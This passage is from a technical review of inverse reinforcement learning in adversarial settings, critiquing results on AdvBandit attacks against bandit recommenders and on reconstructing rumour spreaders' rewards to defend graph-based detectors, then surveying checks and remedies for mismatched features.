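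The victim's regret was 673 when the attack used the inferred reward, 628 when it used the true reward, and 412 when it used a model of the victim trained by behaviour cloning. Random changes made without any model gave 134, so the surrogate clearly contained useful information. AdvBandit attacked only 200 rounds, so at least 473 of the 673 wrong choices came in rounds it did not attack. Many of these probably resulted from what the victim had learned from altered inputs.

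Telikani and Gandomi conclude that IRL accurately captured the victim's policy, because attacks based on the inferred and true rewards had similar results. Similar damage is weak evidence of this, since two attackers can do the same amount of harm with different models of the victim. Attacks based on the inferred reward succeeded less often, 42 per cent of the time against 47 for the true reward, yet did slightly more damage. Lyu and colleagues' reconstructed attackers also did more damage than the originals, nearly four times as much.

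AdvBandit's advantage over behaviour cloning must also come from something other than the fitting objective, such as the form of the network, because for single choices both methods normally fit a model by making the observed choices as probable as possible. AdvBandit's model includes an estimate of the victim's uncertainty, which the victim uses to decide what to explore.

The paper also reports three different regrets for the same data, victim, number of rounds and number of attacks: 673 in one table, 573 in another and 393 in a third. The last is lower than the result for behaviour cloning.

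### Does a more accurate surrogate produce a better attack?

Telikani and Gandomi also measured how closely the surrogate matched the victim as they varied the number of recent choices used to fit the surrogate and how often AdvBandit refitted it. For each setting, they report a KL divergence (presumably between the surrogate's policy and the victim's) and the distance between the inferred and true rewards, both on 1,000 test situations. The table gives the results for Yelp.

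| Choices used | Rounds between refits | KL divergence | Reward error | Victim's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 453 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 513 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 553 |
| 400 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 742 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 684 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 615 |
| 800 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 505 |

Closer surrogates generally did more damage. Across the seven settings, regret correlates at about −0.70 with the divergence and −0.77 with the reward error. But the last row has one of the lowest divergences and one of the weakest attacks. Telikani and Gandomi attribute this to old data. The victim keeps learning, so a model fitted to 800 past choices partly describes a policy the victim no longer follows. A platform that reconstructs a rumour spreader from old captures could have the same problem.

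Another test kept the victim fixed and changed the features that AdvBandit uses to tune its attacks. With the 20 raw numbers that describe a situation, the victim's regret was 287. Three automatic methods that compressed these to five numbers gave between 398 and 445, and five purpose-built features gave 673. The raw numbers leave nothing out but produced the weakest attack because, according to Telikani and Gandomi, the tuning method would need about ten times as many samples to learn from them. A representation can contain all the necessary information and still be hard to use, as in the robot scratching task of Tien and colleagues.

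This is the closest AdvBandit comes to testing feature mismatch, but the test is indirect because these features tune the attack and aren't used to infer the victim's reward. AdvBandit infers that reward from the same inputs the victim uses, whereas a platform watching a rumour spreader doesn't have access to the spreader's inputs.

### What AdvBandit's guarantees assume

Telikani and Gandomi prove two bounds, which treat mismatch differently. One limits the attacker's own regret, which is how much worse its settings performed than the best settings for the same method. It allows the surrogate to be wrong, and measures the unavoidable error by

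ε_mis = inf_φ sup_x TV(π*(·|x), π̂_φ(·|x))

Here π* is the victim's policy and π̂_φ is the surrogate's policy with parameters φ. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions. A surrogate's worst-case error is its largest TV distance from the victim's policy over all situations x, and ε_mis is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of φ can achieve.

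Over n attacks, the bound contains terms that grow roughly with √n, plus the term n·ε_mis. Because n·ε_mis grows linearly, it eventually dominates, however small ε_mis is. More data can reduce some of the other terms, but not n·ε_mis.

Telikani and Gandomi put ε_mis at about 0.02, which would add at most 4 over 200 attacks, compared with about 50 for the largest of the other terms. But the 0.02 is a KL divergence on test data, while ε_mis is a total variation distance. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a total variation distance of up to √(0.02/2) = 0.1, which would add 20. Even 20 is too low if the 0.02 is an average, because ε_mis depends on the worst situation.

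A lossy mismatch can make the term much larger. In the earlier example of two accounts with identical surrogate features, the true choices split 70 to 30, but the surrogate could only predict 50 to 50, so ε_mis would be at least 0.2 and the term would reach 40 after 200 attacks.

The other bound gives the minimum damage the attack must do to the victim. It assumes that ε_mis is zero, meaning that some surrogate of the chosen kind matches the victim's policy exactly, which rules out a lossy mismatch that affects the victim's choices. Its proof also has a gap that matters for distorted features. It limits the surrogate's average error on the observed choices, then uses that limit as if it applied to every possible input. In the recommendation example, the weights (12, −10) have no error on the observed choices but very large errors elsewhere, and an attack deliberately creates inputs that the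 victim has not seen.

The damage bound cannot be correct as stated, even without any mismatch. Apart from smaller terms, it says that the victim's regret is at least

B × average of [Δ − 2Lε]⁺

where B is the number of attacks, Δ is the reward gap between the best option and the one the attacker wants chosen, L limits how fast the reward changes with the features, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. If ε is zero, the attacker can't change anything, yet the bound then promises the most damage. The experiments may still show that the attack works, but this bound doesn't explain why.

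### Does training on reconstructed attacks stop real ones?

Lyu and colleagues tested defences on Weibo against three attacks, PageRank, GC-RWCS and PR-BCD, each adding five links. They retrained the detector in three ways:

- *Captured attacks* adds only the captured examples to the training data.
- *Generated attacks* adds new examples produced by an attacking program, which stays fixed.
- *Adversarial training* trains the detector and the attacking program in turn, each against the other.

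In all three, the detector's errors on the attacked graph count eight times as much as its errors on the clean graph. The paper reports accuracy in percentages to four decimal places, but these figures correspond to a test set of 1,017 messages, so one message changes accuracy by 0.098 percentage points. The table gives the results as numbers of messages.

| Defence | Source of the attacks | Correct without attack | Lost to PageRank | Lost to GC-RWCS | Lost to PR-BCD |
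|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 716 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Captured attacks | PageRank | 718 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Captured attacks | GC-RWCS | 720 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Captured attacks | PR-BCD | 715 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Captured attacks | AdRumor-RL | 720 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Captured attacks | All four | 720 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Generated attacks | PageRank | 719 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Generated attacks | GC-RWCS | 717 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
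| Generated attacks | PR-BCD | 716 | 1.1 | 1.5 | gained 1.0 |
| Generated attacks | AdRumor-RL | 719 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Generated attacks | Reconstructed attacker | 719 | 1.1 | 1.5 | gained 1.0 |
| Adversarial training | PageRank | 723 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | GC-RWCS | 714 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training | PR-BCD | 716 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial training | AdRumor-RL | 719 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
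| Adversarial training | Reconstructed attacker | 733 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 |

Some losses are not whole numbers of messages, so they are probably averages over several attacks.

Training on attacks generated by the reconstructed attacker saved about three messages against each of the three attacks. Training on attacks generated by PR-BCD, a published method, gave exactly the same losses. PR-BCD needs full access to the detector, which the platform has because it owns the detector. The platform could therefore have obtained the same protection without capturing any attacks or inferring any reward.

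The differences are also too small to rank the defences. The undefended detector loses at most four or five messages, so a perfect defence could save no more than that. Even if a defence saved five messages and lost none, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6 per cent of the time by a sign test, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The actual savings are smaller. Attacks of 20 links, which Lyu and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper, would have caused more damage for a defence to prevent.

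The table also shows that training against a perfect match for the real attacker does not always reduce the damage. In nine cases, the detector trained on examples of the same attack that it later faced. In six of these, it lost fewer messages than it did without a defence. Training on captured GC-RWCS attacks, or adversarially against GC-RWCS, made no difference to the damage from GC-RWCS, and training on generated PageRank attacks increased the damage from PageRank by one message. If a perfect match helps only sometimes, a successful defence is weak evidence of how closely the reconstructed attacker resembled the real ones.

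After adversarial training against the reconstructed attacker, the detector classified 733 messages correctly without an attack, while the other fifteen detectors got between 714 and 723 right. It therefore also classified the most messages correctly under attack, with about 730 right against PageRank, compared with 721 for the next best detector and 712 for the undefended one. This could be a real benefit, but it comes from higher accuracy on clean data, not from losing fewer messages to attacks. The detector trained against PageRank lost no more messages to any of the three attacks than the one trained against the reconstructed attacker.

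The gain in clean accuracy could also be partly luck. If this detector and the undefended one disagree on 100 messages, chance alone would produce a difference in the number they classify correctly with a standard deviation of 10. The observed difference is 17.

Adversarial training also depends less on the inferred reward. During training, the attacking program changes its policy to cause the detector as many errors as possible. The inferred reward determines the program's starting policy, but the program may soon behave quite differently from the attacker it was meant to copy. This may help the detector, but it makes the result even weaker evidence that the reconstruction was faithful.

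These results don't show whether feature mismatch weakens a defence, because the experiment didn't test the defence against an attacker with matching features. AdRumor-RL, the only attacker whose features the defender shares, supplied training examples but was not one of the three test attacks. Those three were also among the four attacks that supplied captured examples, so the results don't show how a defence would perform against a new kind of attacker. Lyu and colleagues sorted the captured attacks by cost before inferring rewards, and they note that a real platform might not be able to do this accurately.

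## How can a defender detect or reduce the sensitivity?

In the three-account example, badly wrong weights reproduced the captured choices perfectly, so a defender can't conclude from a good fit that its inferred reward is right. The defender has to examine the features, vary them, or test the reward on choices unlike the captured ones.

### Finding the weak directions

The least demanding check uses only the captured attacks and the alternatives available at the time. The platform puts its features into comparable units, computes their covariance Σ under the fitted policy, and looks for very small eigenvalues. The earlier bound on the weight error also holds for each eigenvector separately. If the features have variance λ along an eigenvector and the reward error has standard deviation s, the weights move by at most s/√λ in that direction.

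When the platform misreads account Q's activity as 1.05, s is 0.025 and the two eigenvalues are about 0.117 and 0.000285. The larger eigenvalue's direction is close to the sum of the two weights, and the smaller one's is close to their difference. The sum can therefore be wrong by only about 0.1, while the difference can be wrong by about 2. The platform can safely report that the attacker's weights on influence and activity add up to about 2, but not how that total is split between them.

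The platform has to assume a value for s, because s depends on the attacker's weights and the unknown feature errors. Σ can also be misleading, since the misreading itself reduced the smallest eigenvalue nearly fourfold. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a related problem even with exact features. Its guarantees hold only once the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated information passes a threshold, and the time this takes depends on the unknown reward. In the experiments, the researchers simply use a third of the demonstrations for this phase.

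This check can't reveal a missing feature. If a platform records only follower counts, and these vary widely across accounts, the check will show no weak direction even if the attacker cares only about comments.

### Refitting with other plausible features

The platform can also repeat the fit with several extractors it considers equally reasonable. It might use another formula for influence, compute averages over only part of the network, or shift each value by its likely measurement error. It then compares the inferred rewards on actions the attacker has not yet had the chance to take.

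Suppose the platform thinks its reading of Q's activity could be wrong by 0.05 either way. The table shows how often each fit predicts that the attacker will choose an account with features (2, 0) over one with (0, 1.5). It also shows the predictions for the version of the example with well-separated accounts, (2, 0) and (0, 2.1).

| Error in the reading | Original accounts | Well-separated accounts |
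|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too high | 84% | 63% |
| None | 62% | 62% |
| 0.05 too low | 5% | 61% |

The platform doesn't need to know which reading is right to see that its predictions from the original accounts are unreliable.

The defender should compare predictions or differences in reward rather than fitted weights, because the weights change with the units of the features. It also has to measure the new actions with the same feature extractor it used for the fit. Otherwise, a harmless change, such as a linear mixture of the features, would look harmful.

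*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* includes a useful control for tests like this. One run fixed the weights of the three features that carried about 80 per cent of the total state-cost weight at their true values, so the learner had fewer weights to adjust but its features were still correct. The leader's average return was −141.43, still better than the −153.21 of the "No-Influence" baseline. A platform that removes or merges features could use a similar control to separate the effect of wrong features from that of having fewer weights to adjust.

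Agreement between the refits is reassuring only about the errors the platform thought to include. If every extractor omits comments, all the refits may produce the same wrong reward.

### Predicting attacks in changed conditions

The platform should test the inferred reward on held-out attacks from a different community, or from after a change in its moderation rules, because features that rise together in the other attacks may not do so in these. A random tenth of the captured attacks is a poor test because it involves the same kinds of accounts as the rest.

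This kind of test can work with very few attacks. With weights of (0, 2), the platform expects the attacker to choose the account with features (2, 0) only 5 per cent of the time. If the attacker chose it in six out of ten held-out cases, the probability of six or more such choices under the platform's model would be about two in a million. In the original conditions, however, detecting a misfit could take more than 6,000 choices.

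However, a prediction can fail for reasons other than wrong features. The attacker may have changed its goal or misunderstood the new rules. The test also leaves fewer attacks for the fit, which is a serious problem if the platform has captured only a few.

### Can any reward explain the attacks?

The checks so far compare candidate rewards, but perhaps none of the candidates is close to the truth. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test for this. They model a person who demonstrates a path x to a robot as choosing it with probability

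P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θᵀΦ(x))

where Φ(x) holds the path's total features, treated here as costs, and θ has length 1. The number β measures how consistently the person follows those costs. If β is zero, the person moves at random, and if it is large, the person nearly always takes the best path. Maximum-entropy IRL normally treats β as known. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ, and take a low β for every θ as a sign that the robot lacks a feature the person cares about.

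In one experiment, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency and distance from the table and from a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the inference spread its probability over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

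The test failed in a variant where the person was in another position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and those demonstrations gave high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants went straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. The 12 demonstrations together left the robot less confident than when people really were avoiding the laptop. The test can therefore fail to detect a missing feature that correlates with one the robot already has, until some demonstrations separate the two.

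The test also worked poorly when the robot had the right feature but people found it hard to demonstrate. The best path for staying close to the table dropped to the tabletop at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations gave no clear answer, but all 12 together were enough to identify the right weights.

A platform can apply this test to captured attacks without the attacker's help, because β is the length of the fitted weight vector when θ has length 1. The test would probably detect some lossy mismatches, such as the earlier example in which a hidden feature made the attacker look more random and roughly halved the fitted weight on influence. But it would not detect the failure in the three-account example. The true weights (1, 1) have length 1.41, while the wrong weights (0, 2) and (12, −10) have lengths 2 and 15.6, so the platform would become more confident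 as the error grew.

Benac and colleagues offer another test that needs only recorded data. They fit one reward to all the recorded behaviour, hold it fixed, and look for the smallest adjustment to it for each recorded sequence that would make the actions look nearly optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much information might be missing. They report that the adjustments grew as they removed more information, and that removing unimportant features had little effect.

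This method assumes that the demonstrator acts almost optimally, which is more plausible for the intensive-care doctors in the paper's data than for a rumour spreader trying out links. An attacker who chooses P and Q almost equally often would seem to be using hidden information, even if the platform had the attacker's exact features.

### Penalising large weights

The most familiar remedy for unstable weights is regularisation. Suppose the platform converts the attacker's choices into rewards for P and Q relative to the reference account, y_P and y_Q. It reads their features as (1, 1) and (1, 1.05), and chooses the weights that minimise

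(θ₁ + θ₂ − y_P)² + (θ₁ + 1.05θ₂ − y_Q)² + k(θ₁² + θ₂²)

The last term is a ridge penalty of strength k. The table shows the result for two attackers. One values influence and activity equally, so its rewards are 2 and 2.1. The other values only influence, so its rewards are 2 and 2.

| Penalty k | True weights (1, 1) | True weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 0.0001 | (0.14, 1.86) | (1.86, 0.14) |
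| 0.001 | (0.62, 1.39) | (1.36, 0.62) |
| 0.01 | (0.94, 1.08) | (1.03, 0.94) |

The penalty stabilizes the inferred weights by making them nearly independent of the attacker. At k = 0.01, the weights inferred for the first attacker look almost right, but the platform would infer nearly the same weights for the second attacker, whose weights it would have recovered exactly without a penalty.

This happens because ridge regression keeps a fraction λ/(λ + k) of the fitted weights along each eigenvector. Here k is the penalty, and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix of sums of squares and products of the two accounts' features. A penalty of 0.01 removes almost nothing along the strong direction, where λ is about 4.1, but removes 94 per cent along the weak direction, where λ is about 0.0006. The result is close to the shortest weight vector with the right sum, which has two nearly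 equal weights.

The loss matters when the second attacker faces a new choice, such as between accounts with features (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). The attacker would choose the first account 98 per cent of the time, but the penalised weights predict 66 per cent.

The platform could choose k by testing on held-out choices among the same accounts, but with enough data this would favour almost no penalty, because the wrong weights fit those choices perfectly. It could also shrink the weights towards an informed guess instead of zero. The estimate in the weak direction would then mostly reflect the guess, which is reasonable if the platform has information about attackers from another source and reports that the answer comes from that source.

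### Reweighting the captured attacks

Another approach is to weight the observations so that the features are less correlated. Huang and colleagues do this for programs that learn to control robots from images. Their method chooses weights for the training samples that minimize the weighted covariances between pairs of features. It first passes the features through random cosine functions to reduce non-linear relations too. Removing every correlation is difficult with limited data, so the method concentrates on features that change between environments. It finds them by training a classifier to distinguish the environments and checking which features affect its output most.

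They tested it on five simulated control tasks with unfamiliar video backgrounds and five with altered robot bodies. The table shows the sum of the average rewards over the five tasks in each setting.

| Test setting | Their method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 3,929.5 | 3,734.9 |
| Altered bodies, within the training range | 2,273.4 | 1,975.6 |
| Altered bodies, beyond the training range | 2,253.1 | 1,857.6 |

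In a separate test with a robot arm picking up objects, the method clearly reduced the correlations between an object's mass and the other features. Trying to remove all the correlations at once was much less effective.

These programs received the true reward and learned a policy, so using the method to infer a reward is an extrapolation. A careless version could do harm, because in IRL the attacker's choices are the evidence about its preferences, and reweighting them can change what the attacker seems to want. For example, the platform might read all three accounts correctly but count every choice of Q twice because Q is the only account where activity differs from influence. The attacker would then seem to choose Q 2.2 times as often as P instead of 1.1 times, and the fitted weights would be (−5.9, 7.9) instead of (1, 1).

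The platform avoids this bias if the weight depends only on which options were available, not on which one the attacker chose. It can then give more weight to situations where influence and activity vary separately, if it has captured any. This makes the estimates noisier. If 10 of 1,000 captured choices come from such situations and get half the total weight, the effective sample size falls to about 40.

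### Learning better features

If the hand-picked features are the problem, the platform could try to learn better ones by training a neural network, using only captured attacks, to compute the reward directly from raw data about the computer network. This needs no cooperation, but the neural network then has to use the same few choices to learn both what matters to the attacker and how much.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) separates these two tasks. When a robot cannot explain a person's correction, the person teaches it the missing feature through "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature value should fall along the trace, so a trace of 39 positions gives 741 ordered pairs for training a neural network. The robot then adds the network's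 output to its features and uses the original correction to update the reward.

The researchers compared this method with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL on a real robot arm. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true reward for every amount of data tested. The IRL version did not improve consistently with more demonstrations, although the researchers had chosen informative demonstrations for it and given it more data points. In a simulator, 12 people who were new to the method taught features almost as accurately as the researchers did.

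Correlated inputs caused trouble here too. The raw data was 27 numbers giving positions and orientations, and Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on both at once, so their main results use only positions or only orientations for each feature.

Later work relies on the same kind of help. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates how consistently the demonstrations reflect each feature. A feature with little visible effect may be unimportant to the person, or the person may have overlooked it, so the robot asks for more guidance on the features it is unsure about.

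A rumour spreader will not provide feature traces or answer such questions. The platform's analysts could provide traces, for example by ordering communities from most to least influential, but the network would then learn the analysts' idea of influence instead of the attacker's.

A platform that needs only a good simulated attacker may manage with imperfect features. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that can't copy an expert everywhere, for instance because they perceive the world differently from the expert. They argue that such a learner must interact with its environment to learn which of its unavoidable mistakes seriously hurt its performance. A platform can do this without the real attacker's help by running the simulated attacker against its own detector. Like replaying captured actions, this may improve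 the simulated attacks without correcting the inferred weights.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of producing a single estimate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner can use this distribution to find policies that work under many plausible rewards, or to decide what data to gather next. The exact distribution is usually intractable to compute, so the paper approximates it.

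This helps with scarce data, but can create false confidence when the features are wrong. Suppose the platform reads Q's activity as 1.05 and starts by treating all weights as equally likely. After 15 captured choices, the true weights (1, 1) are only 0.1 standard deviations from the centre of the resulting distribution. After 10,000 choices they are 2.5 standard deviations away, and after 100,000 about 8, so the platform would consider the true weights practically impossible. Bobu and colleagues point out in their study of the robot's confidence that methods of this kind compare the candidates with one another but do not test whether any of them is right.

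The platform could avoid this by treating the features as uncertain too. It would then combine the rewards inferred using several feature extractors, so an error in one extractor would no longer lead the platform to rule out the true reward as it collects more data.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show how to use a set of candidate rewards without assigning probabilities to them. Like Zhou and Li, they minimise the largest possible loss, but they let the loss depend on how the reward will be used. They call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use.

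For example, the platform may want to estimate how much more the attacker values the account with features (2, 0) than the one with (0, 1.5). If Q's activity could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15, the refitted rewards give differences from −3 to 1.67. The midpoint, −0.67, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 2.33. It has the wrong sign, because the true difference is 0.5, but the platform can tell from the large possible error not to rely on it. In every refit, the attacker values Q 0.1 more than P, so the same attacks fully determine that comparison.

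Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward is among the candidates. A platform that has overlooked a feature can't be sure of this, and adding extractors to be safe makes the worst case worse.

### Observing the attacker in more varied situations

More varied observations address the cause of the problem because they can separate features that previously rose together. The experiments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show how much variety can help. The learner received 100 demonstrations in randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. It observed the expert in a single environment, in ten environments in rotation, or in whichever of the ten it judged most informative each time. The researchers then tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

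| How the learner observed the expert | Ten environments that differ about equally | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Most informative each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the environments differed about equally, nearly all of the benefit came from using a variety of them, but the learner's choice of environments also mattered when they differed unevenly. Environments in which the expert could not succeed were sometimes useful too. For example, in a maze with every goal blocked, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach.

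These experiments used exact features, and the expert gave demonstrations wherever the learner asked. An attacker won't give demonstrations on request, but the platform controls part of the attacker's environment and can change the options it offers there.

Suppose the platform adds a decoy account with features (1, 0) to the original three. The attacker with weights (1, 1) would choose it about 14 per cent of the time. If the platform still misreads Q's activity as 1.05, it now infers weights of about (1.00, 1.03) instead of (0, 2). Choices of the decoy show how much the attacker values influence without activity, so the platform no longer has to rely on the small gap between P and Q to infer the weights. The decoy also reduces sampling error, bringing the standard error on each weight below 0.2 with 1,000 captured choices. Reaching that precision with the original accounts took about 10,000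 choices, even with exact features.

To learn from decoys, the platform has to let some attacks proceed, and an attacker who recognises a decoy may avoid it or use it to mislead the platform. Decoys may also differ from real accounts in ways the platform doesn't record. If they are all new and the attacker distrusts new accounts, the platform will underestimate how much the attacker cares about influence.
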